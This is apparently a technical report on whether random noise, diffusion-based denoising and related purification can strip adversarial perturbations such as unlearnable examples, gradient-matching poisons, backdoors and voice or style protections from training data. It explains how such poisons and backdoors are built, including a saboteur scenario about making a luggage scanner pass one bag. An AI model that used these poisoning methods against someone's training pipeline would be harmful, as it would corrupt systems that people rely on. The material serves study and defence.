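# Whether denoising, noise addition and phase randomisation can strip adversarial perturbations from training data

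## What the perturbations do and how cleaning is judged

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or a recording, computed so that a machine-learning model responds to it strongly while people barely notice it. Researchers first studied perturbations to the inputs of trained models, where they can turn a correct classification into a wrong one. Adding perturbations to training data can also spoil the training, steer it, or keep the model from learning a particular style or voice.

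Suppose a company wants to train a model on a few hundred thousand pictures or several thousand songs scraped from the web. Other people added adversarial perturbations to some of the files before posting them, and the company does not know which ones. It can first process every file by adding random noise, by adding noise and then running a denoiser, or by discarding part of each recording's signal and rebuilding it. This processing, called purification, succeeds if it removes the perturbations and still leaves enough of the picture or song to be worth training on.

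In this report, the perturber is whoever adds the perturbation, who might be a saboteur, or an illustrator or singer who does not want a machine to imitate them. The trainer is whoever collects the data, may clean it, and trains on it. These neutral terms help because papers differ on which party is the attacker and which is the defender. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) calls a user who alters their own photos the attacker and the company that scrapes them the defender. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) calls the perturber the defender and the trainer the attacker.

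### Gradient steps under a budget

Training a classifier means lowering its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. At each step the training program computes the gradient, that is, how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters, and shifts the parameters accordingly. A perturber runs the same calculation on the pixels instead. In the version that Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) use in *Unlearnable Examples*, one step is

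$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f'(x'_t), y))\big)$$

Here $x'_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its label, $L$ is the loss and $f'$ is a stand-in model, used because the perturber rarely has access to the trainer's model. The sign function ignores the size of the gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by the fixed amount α. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The steps lower the loss on that image with the minus sign and raise it with a plus sign.

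The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A common choice for images is 8/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most eight. Many papers treat changes of that size as imperceptible by convention, but the limit applies to single pixels and doesn't guarantee that a viewer will see no difference in a flat area such as sky. In audio, the budget limits the change to each sample of the waveform, and some methods add a psychoacoustic model, which predicts what listeners won't hear.

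### Unlearnable examples

A perturber may want a whole collection to be useless for training. Unlearnable examples are training data perturbed throughout, so that a model trained on them does badly on clean test data. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write the aim as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

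The first part is to find the perturbations δ that maximise the trained model's loss on fresh, unperturbed images. The second part is the trainer's ordinary training run on the perturbed images. Nobody can solve this directly for a neural network, because a single step on δ would require differentiating through the entire training run. Perturbers therefore use substitutes, and of the two best-known, one raises the loss and the other lowers it.

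Huang and colleagues lower it. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta} L(f'(x+\delta),y)\Big] \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

and the name "min-min" comes from the two minimisations. The perturber trains the stand-in model for a few steps, adjusts the perturbations so that the loss falls further, and alternates until the model's error rate drops below a threshold. Training changes a model only in response to loss, so images that already produce almost none give it little reason to learn their content, and the perturbation itself becomes a cue for the label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the network ResNet-18 reaches 94.77% clean test accuracy after ordinary training. After training on images that each carry their own error-minimising perturbation it reaches 19.93%. A variant with one shared perturbation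 per class brings it to 16.42%.

Fowl and colleagues raise the loss instead. They take a model with parameters θ* that has already finished training on clean data, hold it fixed, and solve

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i)$$

with 250 gradient steps. ResNet-18 then falls from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. Random noise under the same 8/255 budget leaves it at 90.52%, so the damage does not come from the size of the change. Their explanation is that the perturbations contain real features of the wrong class. When they pushed every dog picture towards "cat" but kept the label "dog", the trained network went on to call clean cats dogs. Relabelling the perturbed images with the class that the crafting model saw in them lifted accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%.

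The two papers seem to disagree, since Huang and colleagues reported that error-maximising perturbations, computed separately for each image, do not stop a network from learning. They used 20 gradient steps, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the step count. Liu and colleagues compute their own perturbations with a plain linear classifier in under a minute on one graphics processor, and these reduce ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. This suggests that the signal a cleaning step has to destroy may be a rather crude cue that happens to predict the label.

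The effect of perturbations depends heavily on how much of the training data they cover. When Huang and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 86.85% accuracy, slightly above the 84.30% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. The perturbed images added little but did no harm. A person who perturbs all of their own pictures can still benefit. In a face-recognition test with 50 perturbed identities among more than ten thousand, the model recognised those 50 with 16% accuracy and the others with 86%.

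### Targeted poisons and backdoors

A saboteur usually wants the model to seem to work, and a targeted poison allows this by making the trained model misclassify one chosen input. The poison consists of a few perturbed, correctly labelled training examples. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that sorts luggage images. The saboteur wants one particular bag to pass as safe, can alter only a small part of the training set, and knows that a person will check the labels.

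Inserting the bag itself with the label "safe" would teach the model the wrong answer, but the check would catch it. Geiping and colleagues therefore imitate its effect. They compute the gradient that the mislabelled bag would produce, then perturb harmless images so that their combined training gradient points in nearly the same direction, by maximising the cosine similarity between the two. Each training step on those images then also moves the model towards the wrong answer for the bag. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, altering one training image in two thousand within a budget of 8/255 produced the intended error in a newly trained ResNet-18 about 80% of the time.

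A backdoor is behaviour planted through training data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *FoggySight* (2020), a paper on facial privacy, describes earlier work in which a small number of altered face photos taught a recognition model to identify anyone who presented a key pattern as a particular person. The attacker must be able to add the trigger to an input later, which a targeted poison does not require, but need not choose that input in advance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* that accuracy on clean inputs stays normal with a backdoor, whereas unlearnable data lowers it overall.

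### Protecting a style or a voice

The owner of a work or a voice adds protective perturbations to hinder imitation by a generative model. For pictures, the usual threat is fine-tuning, a short period of extra training for a finished image generator. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) needed only 18 images per artist for fine-tuning. They examined the protection tools Glaze and Mist, which disturb the encoder that compresses a picture into numbers, and Anti-DreamBooth, which disturbs the component that predicts and removes noise.

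Voice cloning often involves no training. The "trainer" only conditions an already trained model on someone's recording. The model computes an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the speaker's timbre) from a few seconds of speech and uses it to generate new sentences. Tools such as AntiFake perturb the recording so that the clone no longer resembles the speaker.

If someone trains on the recordings, the perturber needs a different objective. *SafeSpeech* (2025) argues that protections built as ordinary adversarial examples fail at the training stage, and applies the error-minimising idea to speech synthesis. The part of the synthesiser's loss that governs how long sounds last depends only on the text, so changing the audio cannot affect it. *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) counts protection as successful if a model trained on the perturbed speech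 produces unusable audio full of background noise. HarmonyCloak has a similar goal for music.

### Acting through the training run

An adversarial example has to fool a finished model once, while a perturbation in training data has to change the parameters of a model that will usually be given clean inputs after training. The perturber's task is harder in one respect, because the perturber does not control the randomness in training, such as the starting parameters, the order of the images, and the crops and flips that trainers routinely apply. Geiping and colleagues measured the effect of crops and flips on CIFAR-10. Poisons computed without accounting for them succeeded in 100% of runs when the trainer used none, and in 32.5% when the trainer used them. When the computation included such transformations, the success rate rose back to 91.25%.

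A weak perturbation can disrupt training if it is repeated across thousands of pictures. Huang and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10, without computing any gradients. Separate noise for each picture had almost no effect, but one pattern of the same size shared by all pictures of a class stopped the network from learning useful content after about fifteen passes through the data. A trainer who stopped early could still escape the effect. Tests on already trained classifiers therefore do not settle how well a cleaning method works on training data, because a residue too faint to flip any single prediction might still be learnable if it recurs in every picture of a class.

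### Who moves first

The perturber publishes a file once, but the trainer can keep it and choose the cleaning method and model later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues model this as a game in which users post new perturbed photos each round and the trainer keeps everything from earlier rounds. Because faces change slowly, a trainer who finds a method that defeats last year's perturbations can train on last year's photos and ignore newer protections. The researchers tested *Fawkes* (2020), a tool that alters portraits so that recognition models learn the wrong features of a person. The version released in July 2020 failed against a face-recognition model published in March 2021. A trainer who doesn't want to wait for a better model can run the public tool on other photos, collect before-and-after pairs, and train a model to treat both versions alike.

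The order is reversed in attacks on finished models, where the model's owner commits to a defence first and the attacker adapts to it. This is one reason so many such defences have failed. Hönig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to art, where the artist must anticipate every later method but the imitator needs only one that works.

The argument is strong on permanence, but it does not show that a perturbation is worthless in the meantime, and some perturbers may care mostly about the next year or two. It also assumes that the trainer can tell whether a cleaning method has worked. Someone who imitates a painter or clones a voice can inspect the result and try again. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *De-AntiFake* that a disappointing first clone hints that the recording is protected. A targeted poison gives no such hint because it barely changes validation accuracy, so the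 trainer still acts second but may not know there is anything to respond to.

### Measures of success

For unlearnable examples, the measure of cleaning is how much clean test accuracy it recovers. The trainer cleans the perturbed set, trains a model on it, and tests the model on unperturbed images. The resulting accuracy has to be compared with the accuracy from training on the perturbed set without cleaning and from training on unperturbed data. Fowl and colleagues report 6.25% and 94.56% for these, respectively, so a method that reached 80% would have recovered about 74 of the 88 lost percentage points. The remaining loss could come from leftover perturbation or from detail that the cleaning erased, and distinguishing the two requires a run with the same cleaning applied to unperturbed data.

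The effect of the training procedure can also be mistaken for an effect of cleaning. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained ResNet-18 reaches 64.93% accuracy on uncleaned error-minimising data when its first two blocks are frozen, against 18.47% when no layers are frozen.

The poison success rate measures how well a targeted poison works. Geiping and colleagues draw ten random combinations of poison and target, train eight new models on each, and count a success only when the model gives the target the label the saboteur intended rather than another wrong one. A cleaning method should reduce this rate without lowering accuracy on other inputs. For backdoors, the analogous rate is measured on inputs that carry the trigger.

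For artistic style, Hönig and colleagues use human preference. An annotator sees two generated pictures, one from a model fine-tuned on protected art after cleaning and one from a model fine-tuned on unperturbed art by the same artist. Ten prompts and five annotators give 50 judgements per artist, and the score is the share that favours the cleaned version:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\ \sum_{\text{annotators}} \mathbb{1}[\text{cleaned version preferred}]$$

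A score of 50% means no difference, so the protection is gone, while a score near 0% means it holds. The team used human judges because automated similarity scores had proved unreliable for style. The annotators were online workers, since most artists the team approached were reluctant to take part, and the team defends this choice by arguing that lay viewers are potential customers. The score measures whether imitations made from cleaned art do as well as those made from unperturbed art, not how closely they resemble the artist's work. In many comparisons where the annotators unanimously preferred the other picture to the cleaned version, neither matched the original style well.

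Studies of cloned speech usually test the clone with a speaker verification system, software that decides whether a recording comes from a claimed speaker. The cloner succeeds if the system accepts the clone; otherwise the protector does. Fan and colleagues set a stricter standard for the protector, whose recording must still sound like the speaker while its clone fails to convince both human listeners and the verification system. The cloner needs to pass only one of these tests, so a low acceptance rate alone does not prove that a voice is safe from imitation. Some papers measure the protector's success instead, so a lower number means the cleaning worked better. *TTS-Guard* (2026), for example, reports an effective protection rate for AntiFake of 0.97 before purification and 0.41 after it.

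## Adding random noise without denoising

The simplest way to clean training data is to add random noise to every image and train on the result. Usually the trainer draws a separate number for each pixel value from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. An image x that carries a perturbation d then becomes x + d + n, where n is the noise, so d is still present. Noise can help only by making d hard to detect or useless to the network, and it can make d useless without making it hard to detect.

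### How clearly a pattern shows through noise

Suppose someone knows d and wants to tell whether noisy data contain it. Leave the picture aside for now, so that the data are either n alone or d + n. The best test is a matched filter: multiply each value by the corresponding value of d, add up the products, and divide by the length of d, written ||d||, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the pattern is present, the score is

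$$\frac{\langle d,\, d+n\rangle}{\|d\|} = \|d\| + \frac{\langle d, n\rangle}{\|d\|}$$

The second term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, and its standard deviation is s whatever the pattern. The score therefore has a mean of ||d|| with the pattern and zero without it, and a standard deviation of s in both cases. The two means are ||d||/s standard deviations apart.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If a perturbation changes each by 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, its length is

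$$\|d\| = \sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

Noise with s = 0.1 is about three times as large as the perturbation at any single value and makes the image visibly grainy. But the whole pattern still stands out from the noise by about 17 standard deviations (1.74/0.1 = 17.4). To reduce that to one, the trainer would need s = 1.74, which is larger than the full range from black to white. The ratio increases with image size, reaching about 122 at 224 × 224 pixels, where the same budget gives a length of about 12.2.

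The pattern is even easier to detect when many images share it. If n images carry the same d, averaging them reduces the noise to s/√n, and the ratio becomes √n·||d||/s. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a pattern shared by a whole class would stand out by more than 1,200 standard deviations. Drawing new noise on every pass through the data does not prevent this, because it supplies more noisy copies to average.

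This is an idealised linear calculation. It assumes a test that is given d in advance, while a network has to learn d during training, and it ignores the image, which also obscures the pattern. The ratio is an upper limit on how detectable a perturbation is under noise and does not predict a trained network's accuracy.

### Why a visible cue can still lose influence

A classifier doesn't have to use every cue it can detect. In *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyse a simple classifier that separates two classes using a genuine feature and a planted one. The best such classifier weights each feature by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. A planted pattern that is nearly identical across a class has very small variance, so it gets a very large weight even though the perturbation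 budget keeps the difference between classes small.

Noise increases both variances by s², and the planted feature loses more weight because its variance was so small. In a made-up example, both features differ by 2 between the classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for the genuine feature and 0.05 for the planted one. Their weights are 2 and 800. Noise with s = 0.1 changes these to 1.98 and 160, so the planted feature's advantage falls from a factor of 400 to about 80. The classifier still relies on it almost entirely, but much stronger noise would bring the two weights close together. This linear model suggests that noise will partly restore accuracy on unlearnable examples, and that it will help least where the planted feature is most uniform.

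### Plain Gaussian noise on unlearnable examples

*Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) tests Gaussian noise directly, as one of several countermeasures against both older perturbations and a new method that hides one picture inside another within the 8/255 budget. The paper gives the noise as N(0, 0.1) on pixels scaled from −0.5 to 0.5, but doesn't specify whether 0.1 is the standard deviation or the variance. If it is the variance, s is about 0.32 and a full-budget pattern stands out by 5.5 standard deviations instead of 17. The table gives a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

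| Perturbation in the training set | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59 | 88.71 |
| Error-minimising | 10.10 | 32.96 |
| Error-minimising, built to resist adversarial training | 29.00 | 39.97 |
| Autoregressive (regular fine texture) | 13.31 | 42.29 |
| Hidden picture, identical across a class | 10.08 | 30.23 |
| Hidden picture, varied within a class | 12.93 | 65.11 |
| Adversarial examples from a fully trained model | 25.90 | 88.66 |

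Adversarial training means training on images that the trainer keeps perturbing to raise the loss. Adding the same noise to unperturbed images gives 88.71% accuracy, which is the fair upper limit for noise. Against error-minimising perturbations, noise recovers about 23 of the 79 percentage points between 10.10% and that limit. The two hidden-picture rows fit the argument about repetition, since noise helps far more when the concealed pictures share only their outline and differ in texture. Huang and colleagues similarly found that stronger augmentations, such as blanking out squares or blending pairs of images, partly removed perturbations computed separately for each image but had much less effect on those shared by a class.

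Noise removes the effect completely only in the last row, which shows Fowl and colleagues' perturbations. Yu and colleagues single these out as a possible exception to their account. An adversarial example can greatly change a network's internal representation of an image while barely changing its pixels, so the perturbations need not look alike across a class. Their effect depends on how the network responds to fine detail, and noise disturbs that response. However, the reproduced attack was weak. It left accuracy at 25.90% before any noise was added, compared with the 6.25% that Fowl and colleagues reported, so its effect may have been easier to remove than the original's.

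Spatial frequency probably contributes too. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) shows that perturbations computed against a barely trained model tend to be smooth patches of colour, while those computed against a fully trained one are fine-grained. A network that averages a block of 16 neighbouring pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of four and leaves a smooth patch almost intact, but much of a fine pattern cancels along with the noise. This can't be the whole explanation, because autoregressive perturbations are fine-grained as well and still held accuracy to 42.29%. (The column headed "Gaussian" in that paper's results refers to blurring, a different operation. Blurring left the adversarial-example perturbations at 9.26%.)

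Results on other datasets are less consistent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, noise raises accuracy on autoregressive data from 1.50% to 59.34%, close to the ceiling of 62.41%. Accuracy reaches only 22.42% when the perturbation is made of coloured patches, a very simple cue. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the order of the two hidden-picture versions reverses, with 27.48% for the identical pictures and 19.04% for the varied ones. One CIFAR-100 row is hard to trust. Noise seems to raise accuracy on error-minimising data from 2.84% to 62.01%, but a blur too narrow to change an image noticeably seems to raise it to 73.47%, and the same blur does nothing for such data on CIFAR-10. The perturbation in that row may have failed to affect the network for some reason unrelated to cleaning.

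Instead of adding a pattern, *CUDA* (2023) blurs the images of each class with a slightly different filter, and the network learns to recognise the blur. A ResNet-18 trained on such data correctly classifies 99.91% of test images that carry their class's blur, but only 18.48% of ordinary test images. Blur changes how neighbouring pixels vary together. Independent noise adds the same variance to every pixel in every class, so it leaves those differences between classes in place. With noise at level 0.5 and a vote over noisy copies of each test image, the network reached 43.85%. Noise that strong also damages the genuine content of the images, which causes some of the remaining shortfall.

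These tests date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since tried to design perturbations that withstand stronger countermeasures. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes perturbations that do not depend on any one frequency band. Under augmentation and adversarial training, they kept the accuracy of trained models low, often close to random guessing. The older figures may therefore overstate how well noise works against current methods.

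### Targeted poisons and friendly noise

Noise affects targeted poisons much more. The gradient-matching poisons of Geiping and colleagues contain no cue that predicts a label, and they depend on the training gradient at the exact pixel values chosen. Noise changes those values, which may change the gradient's direction. Averaging over many noise draws does not restore the match, because a network's gradient is nonlinear in the pixels, so its average around a point generally differs from its value at that point. A targeted poison also uses few images, each with its own perturbation, so no common pattern accumulates across them.

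Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, base a defence on this fragility. They observe that an effective poison sits in a small region where the training loss is unusually high, and that the network's output varies a lot around it. Moving every training image as far as possible could counter the poison, but large random changes also harm ordinary learning, so they look for large changes that barely change the network's output.

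The trainer first trains the network for five passes through the data, adding only random noise, so that it has a rough idea of the classes but the poison has had little time to act. Then, for each image $x_i$, the trainer computes the friendly noise

$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \zeta}\; D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda\|\epsilon\|_2$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted class probabilities change when ε is added. The second term rewards a larger ε, the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, and ζ caps the change to any one pixel value. The trainer finds ε with gradient steps like those a perturber uses, then keeps it fixed for the rest of training and adds it to the image with new random noise at every step. Friendly noise mostly alters areas where the network is robust,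 while the random noise also alters the areas that friendly noise leaves largely unchanged.

The main test used CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned by gradient matching, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Across 20 poisoned datasets, the attack succeeded 75% of the time against an undefended ResNet-18, which had a test accuracy of 93.50%. Combining friendly noise and Gaussian noise, each at size 16/255, reduced the success rate to 0% and lowered test accuracy to 91.50%. The whole training run took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for a form of adversarial training that also reduced the success rate to 0%.

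The same paper also tested random noise alone, at 32/255. Gaussian noise alone also gave 0% attack success, with 89.46% accuracy, so adding the friendly component raised accuracy by about two points. But uniform noise alone gave 0% success and 91.61% accuracy, slightly better than the combined method with Gaussian noise. One successful attack in 20 datasets changes the success rate by five percentage points, so the experiment can't separate the better variants. The results are good evidence that noise works against gradient matching, but weaker evidence that the optimised friendly component helps. The size of the noise also matters, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small random noise failed to break such attacks.

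A perturbation that changes every value by 16/255 has a length of about 3.5 on CIFAR-10. Dividing that length by the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, 32/255, gives a matched-filter ratio of about 28. The poison fails even though a detector that knew the perturbation would easily find it in the noise.

Other attacks were more resistant. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the training images. Friendly noise combined with Bernoulli noise, which moves each value up or down by a fixed amount, reduced its success from 83.48% to 21.52%. Against two poisons aimed at transfer learning, where only the last layer of an already trained network is retrained, success fell from 100% to 35% and 30%, but accuracy also fell from about 92% to about 79%. Noise probably reduces accuracy more when a network cannot adapt its inner layers to noisy images.

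A saboteur can prepare for random noise by finding a perturbation that works on average over a sample of draws. Geiping and colleagues recovered most of their lost success against crops and flips this way. Liu and colleagues' argument that a saboteur cannot prepare, because there are too many possible draws, is therefore weak. Their experiment is better evidence. Sleeper Agent's success against the defence was 31.05% when the saboteur included Bernoulli noise in computing the perturbation, compared with 21.52% otherwise. Both figures have an uncertainty of eight or nine points, so the increase may be due to chance.

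Noise that works against a saboteur's poison is unlikely to work as well against unlearnable examples, where the data's owner has perturbed the whole collection. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) applied defences designed for data poisoning to unlearnable examples, and the resulting accuracy was close to random guessing.

### Certificates from randomised smoothing

The experiments so far tested particular perturbations, and a new one might withstand noise better. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain size. It adds noise many times and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictions. It began as a defence for trained models, with the noise added to the test input. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended it to training data, tested it on a subset of MNIST, a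 collection of handwritten digits, and found that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed the idea further. For CIFAR-10 they make 1,000 copies of the training set, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and train one model per copy. Each model also has its own fixed noise vector, which it adds to any input before classifying it. The models then vote. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that a model trained in this way chooses the winning class, and $p_B$ an upper bound for the runner-up. If $\delta_i$ is the perturbation on training image i, the outcome of the vote is guaranteed to be the same as without the perturbations whenever

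$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Dividing both sides by σ puts the matched-filter ratio on the left, now for the training set as a whole. The proof relies on the same kind of optimal test. If even the best test often confuses the noisy perturbed dataset with the noisy clean one, then no training procedure can react to the difference often enough to overturn a clear vote. When r images carry one pattern, the permitted length of that pattern shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, the counterpart of the √n gain from repetition.

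The guarantee holds with high statistical confidence, but it covers only the perturbations, not labels that the saboteur has changed. The prediction may still be wrong even when the guarantee holds.

The certified radius is small. It is 1.28σ when the votes split 90% to 10%. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models supports only about 2.5σ at the error rate Weber and colleagues allow, because a finite number of models cannot establish a probability of one. They use σ = 0.2 for CIFAR-10, so the largest radius is about 0.5, and the combined perturbation to the whole training set must fit within it. Changing every pixel value in just one CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74. The length is about 39 for 500 such images, or 1% of the training set, and about 389 for all 50,000. Certifying the last case would take noise with a σ of roughly 158, on a scale where white is 1.

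Weber and colleagues tested backdoor patterns of length 0.1, about a seventeenth of that single full-budget perturbation, and fine-tuned their models on 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training data. On inputs whose trigger had fooled an ordinary model, the vote was correct for about 43% and both correct and certified for about 24%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from about 60% to 57%.

The gap between 24% and 43% shows that a perturbation outside the radius does not necessarily succeed. The bound is tight in the sense that some classifier with the same vote shares would fail just beyond it, but a real network may not. The gradient-matching poisons in the friendly-noise experiment had a combined length of up to about 78, far more than any practical certificate could cover, yet plain Gaussian noise stopped them in all 20 datasets.

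## Adding noise and then denoising: how diffusion purification works

Training on noisy images lowers accuracy, so a trainer can run a denoiser after adding the noise. This should recover most of the picture, and the hope is that it also removes the perturbation. Most recent work uses a diffusion model as the denoiser, which is a generative model trained to remove Gaussian noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard procedure, DiffPure, to protect trained classifiers by purifying every test image before it is classified. A trainer can also run it once on every image in a training set.

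### DiffPure step by step

Developers train a diffusion model by adding known amounts of Gaussian noise to ordinary images and adjusting a network until it estimates that noise well. The estimate also gives the score, the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image more probable. Nie and colleagues use published diffusion models unchanged, so DiffPure needs neither examples of the perturbation nor knowledge of the classifier.

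Diffusion time t runs from 0, a noise-free image, to 1, which is practically pure noise. The trainer chooses the purification strength t* and adds all the noise at once. For a possibly perturbed image $x_a$, the forward formula is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and β(s) is the rate at which noise is added at time s and rises linearly. As t* grows, α falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades and the noise strengthens. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues use t* = 0.1 against perturbations of up to 8/255. If β has its usual end values of 0.1 and 20, α(0.1) is about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

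The reverse process goes back to t = 0 in small steps of length Δ = 0.001, which makes 100 steps from t* = 0.1. Each step computes

$$x(t-\Delta) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x(t)+2\,s_\theta(x(t),t)\big]\Delta + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta}\;z$$

where $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the score and z is new Gaussian noise. The x(t) inside the brackets reverses the fading, the score removes some of the estimated noise, and z puts a little randomness back. The image at t = 0 is the output. The procedure never uses $x_a$ again after the forward step, so the diffusion model has to supply any detail that the noise destroyed.

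On CIFAR-10, perturbations computed against the classifier alone reduced its accuracy to 0%. When DiffPure processed such images first, accuracy was 89.58%, about the same as the 89.02% for unperturbed images. This is encouraging for perturbations that weren't designed to withstand DiffPure, but the classifier had already been trained, so the test doesn't show how any perturbation left after purification would affect training.

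### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem concerns the distribution of clean images, p, and the distribution of perturbed images, q. If both go through the forward process, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0$$

so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them never grows as noise is added, and it keeps shrinking until the two distributions coincide. Nie and colleagues conclude that increasing noise "washes out" the perturbation.

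The theorem compares populations of images, so it does not establish that an individual image's details are recovered. At t = 1, both populations are practically pure noise and the divergence between them is close to zero, but nothing is left of any particular image. A denoiser starting from there would produce plausible images unrelated to the originals.

It also leaves open whether a model trained on the output is unharmed, because divergence adds up over independent images. If purified perturbed images differed from purified clean ones by a divergence of only 0.01 each, the total for a class of 5,000 images would be 50, which is easily enough to tell the two sets apart.

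The second theorem limits the distance between the purified image $\hat x(0)$ and the clean image x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat x(0)-x\| \le \|d\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s \quad\text{with}\quad \gamma=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\!\beta(s)\,ds$$

where d is the perturbation, $C_\delta$ depends on the number of pixel values and on δ, and $C_s$ limits the size of the score. The first term is the full length of the perturbation, and the other two grow with t*. The bound is therefore smallest at t* = 0, when the trainer does nothing and the whole perturbation remains. It limits the damage purification can do, but it can never show that purification has brought an image closer to the original.

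The bound is also loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 14 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, compared with 1.74 for a full-budget perturbation.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purification moved perturbed images further from their clean versions. For CIFAR-10, the average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and a measure of structural similarity, for which 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew for ImageNet, for other kinds of attack and for a deterministic sampling method. The denoiser in these models therefore does not lead a perturbed image back to its clean original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purification tends to weaken or redirect perturbations and rarely restores the original response. Diffusion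 purifiers make structured changes even to clean images, whereas blurring and JPEG compression leave them almost unchanged.

### How much of the perturbation gets through

The matched-filter ratio from the previous section measures how well DiffPure's noise hides a perturbation. The forward step slightly reduces the image's contrast, so the noise has to be rescaled to match. At t* = 0.1, the rescaled noise has a standard deviation of 0.34 on the scale from −1 to 1, or 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. A full-budget perturbation still stands out by about ten standard deviations (1.74/0.17 ≈ 10). Reducing the ratio to one would require a t* of about 0.5, which would leave the image with only 28% of its contrast.

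The noise has not hidden the perturbation, so the perturbation disappears only if the denoising network estimates it as part of the noise and not as image content.

An example that Nie and colleagues use to check their gradient calculations helps to explain when this happens. The data follow a bell curve, so the effect of noising and denoising has an exact formula. Suppose that natural images vary along the direction of the perturbation with variance v, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image. It follows from their formula that the fraction of the perturbation that survives, on average, is

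$$\frac{v}{v+s^2}$$

With s = 0.17, the denoiser keeps about 8% of the strength of a pattern along which natural images have a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 90% if the standard deviation is 0.5. It therefore removes patterns that are unusual for an image and leaves those that could plausibly be part of one.

Liu and Wei found a similar effect in real diffusion models, even though real images do not follow a bell curve. When they purified many slightly different versions of an image with the same random numbers, the typical distance from the centre of the group shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. According to their analysis, the shrinkage mainly affects changes that lead away from natural images, while changes that resemble natural variation largely survive. A perturbation made of ordinary image structure, such as a second picture hidden inside the first, might therefore survive purification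 better than a fine artificial texture.

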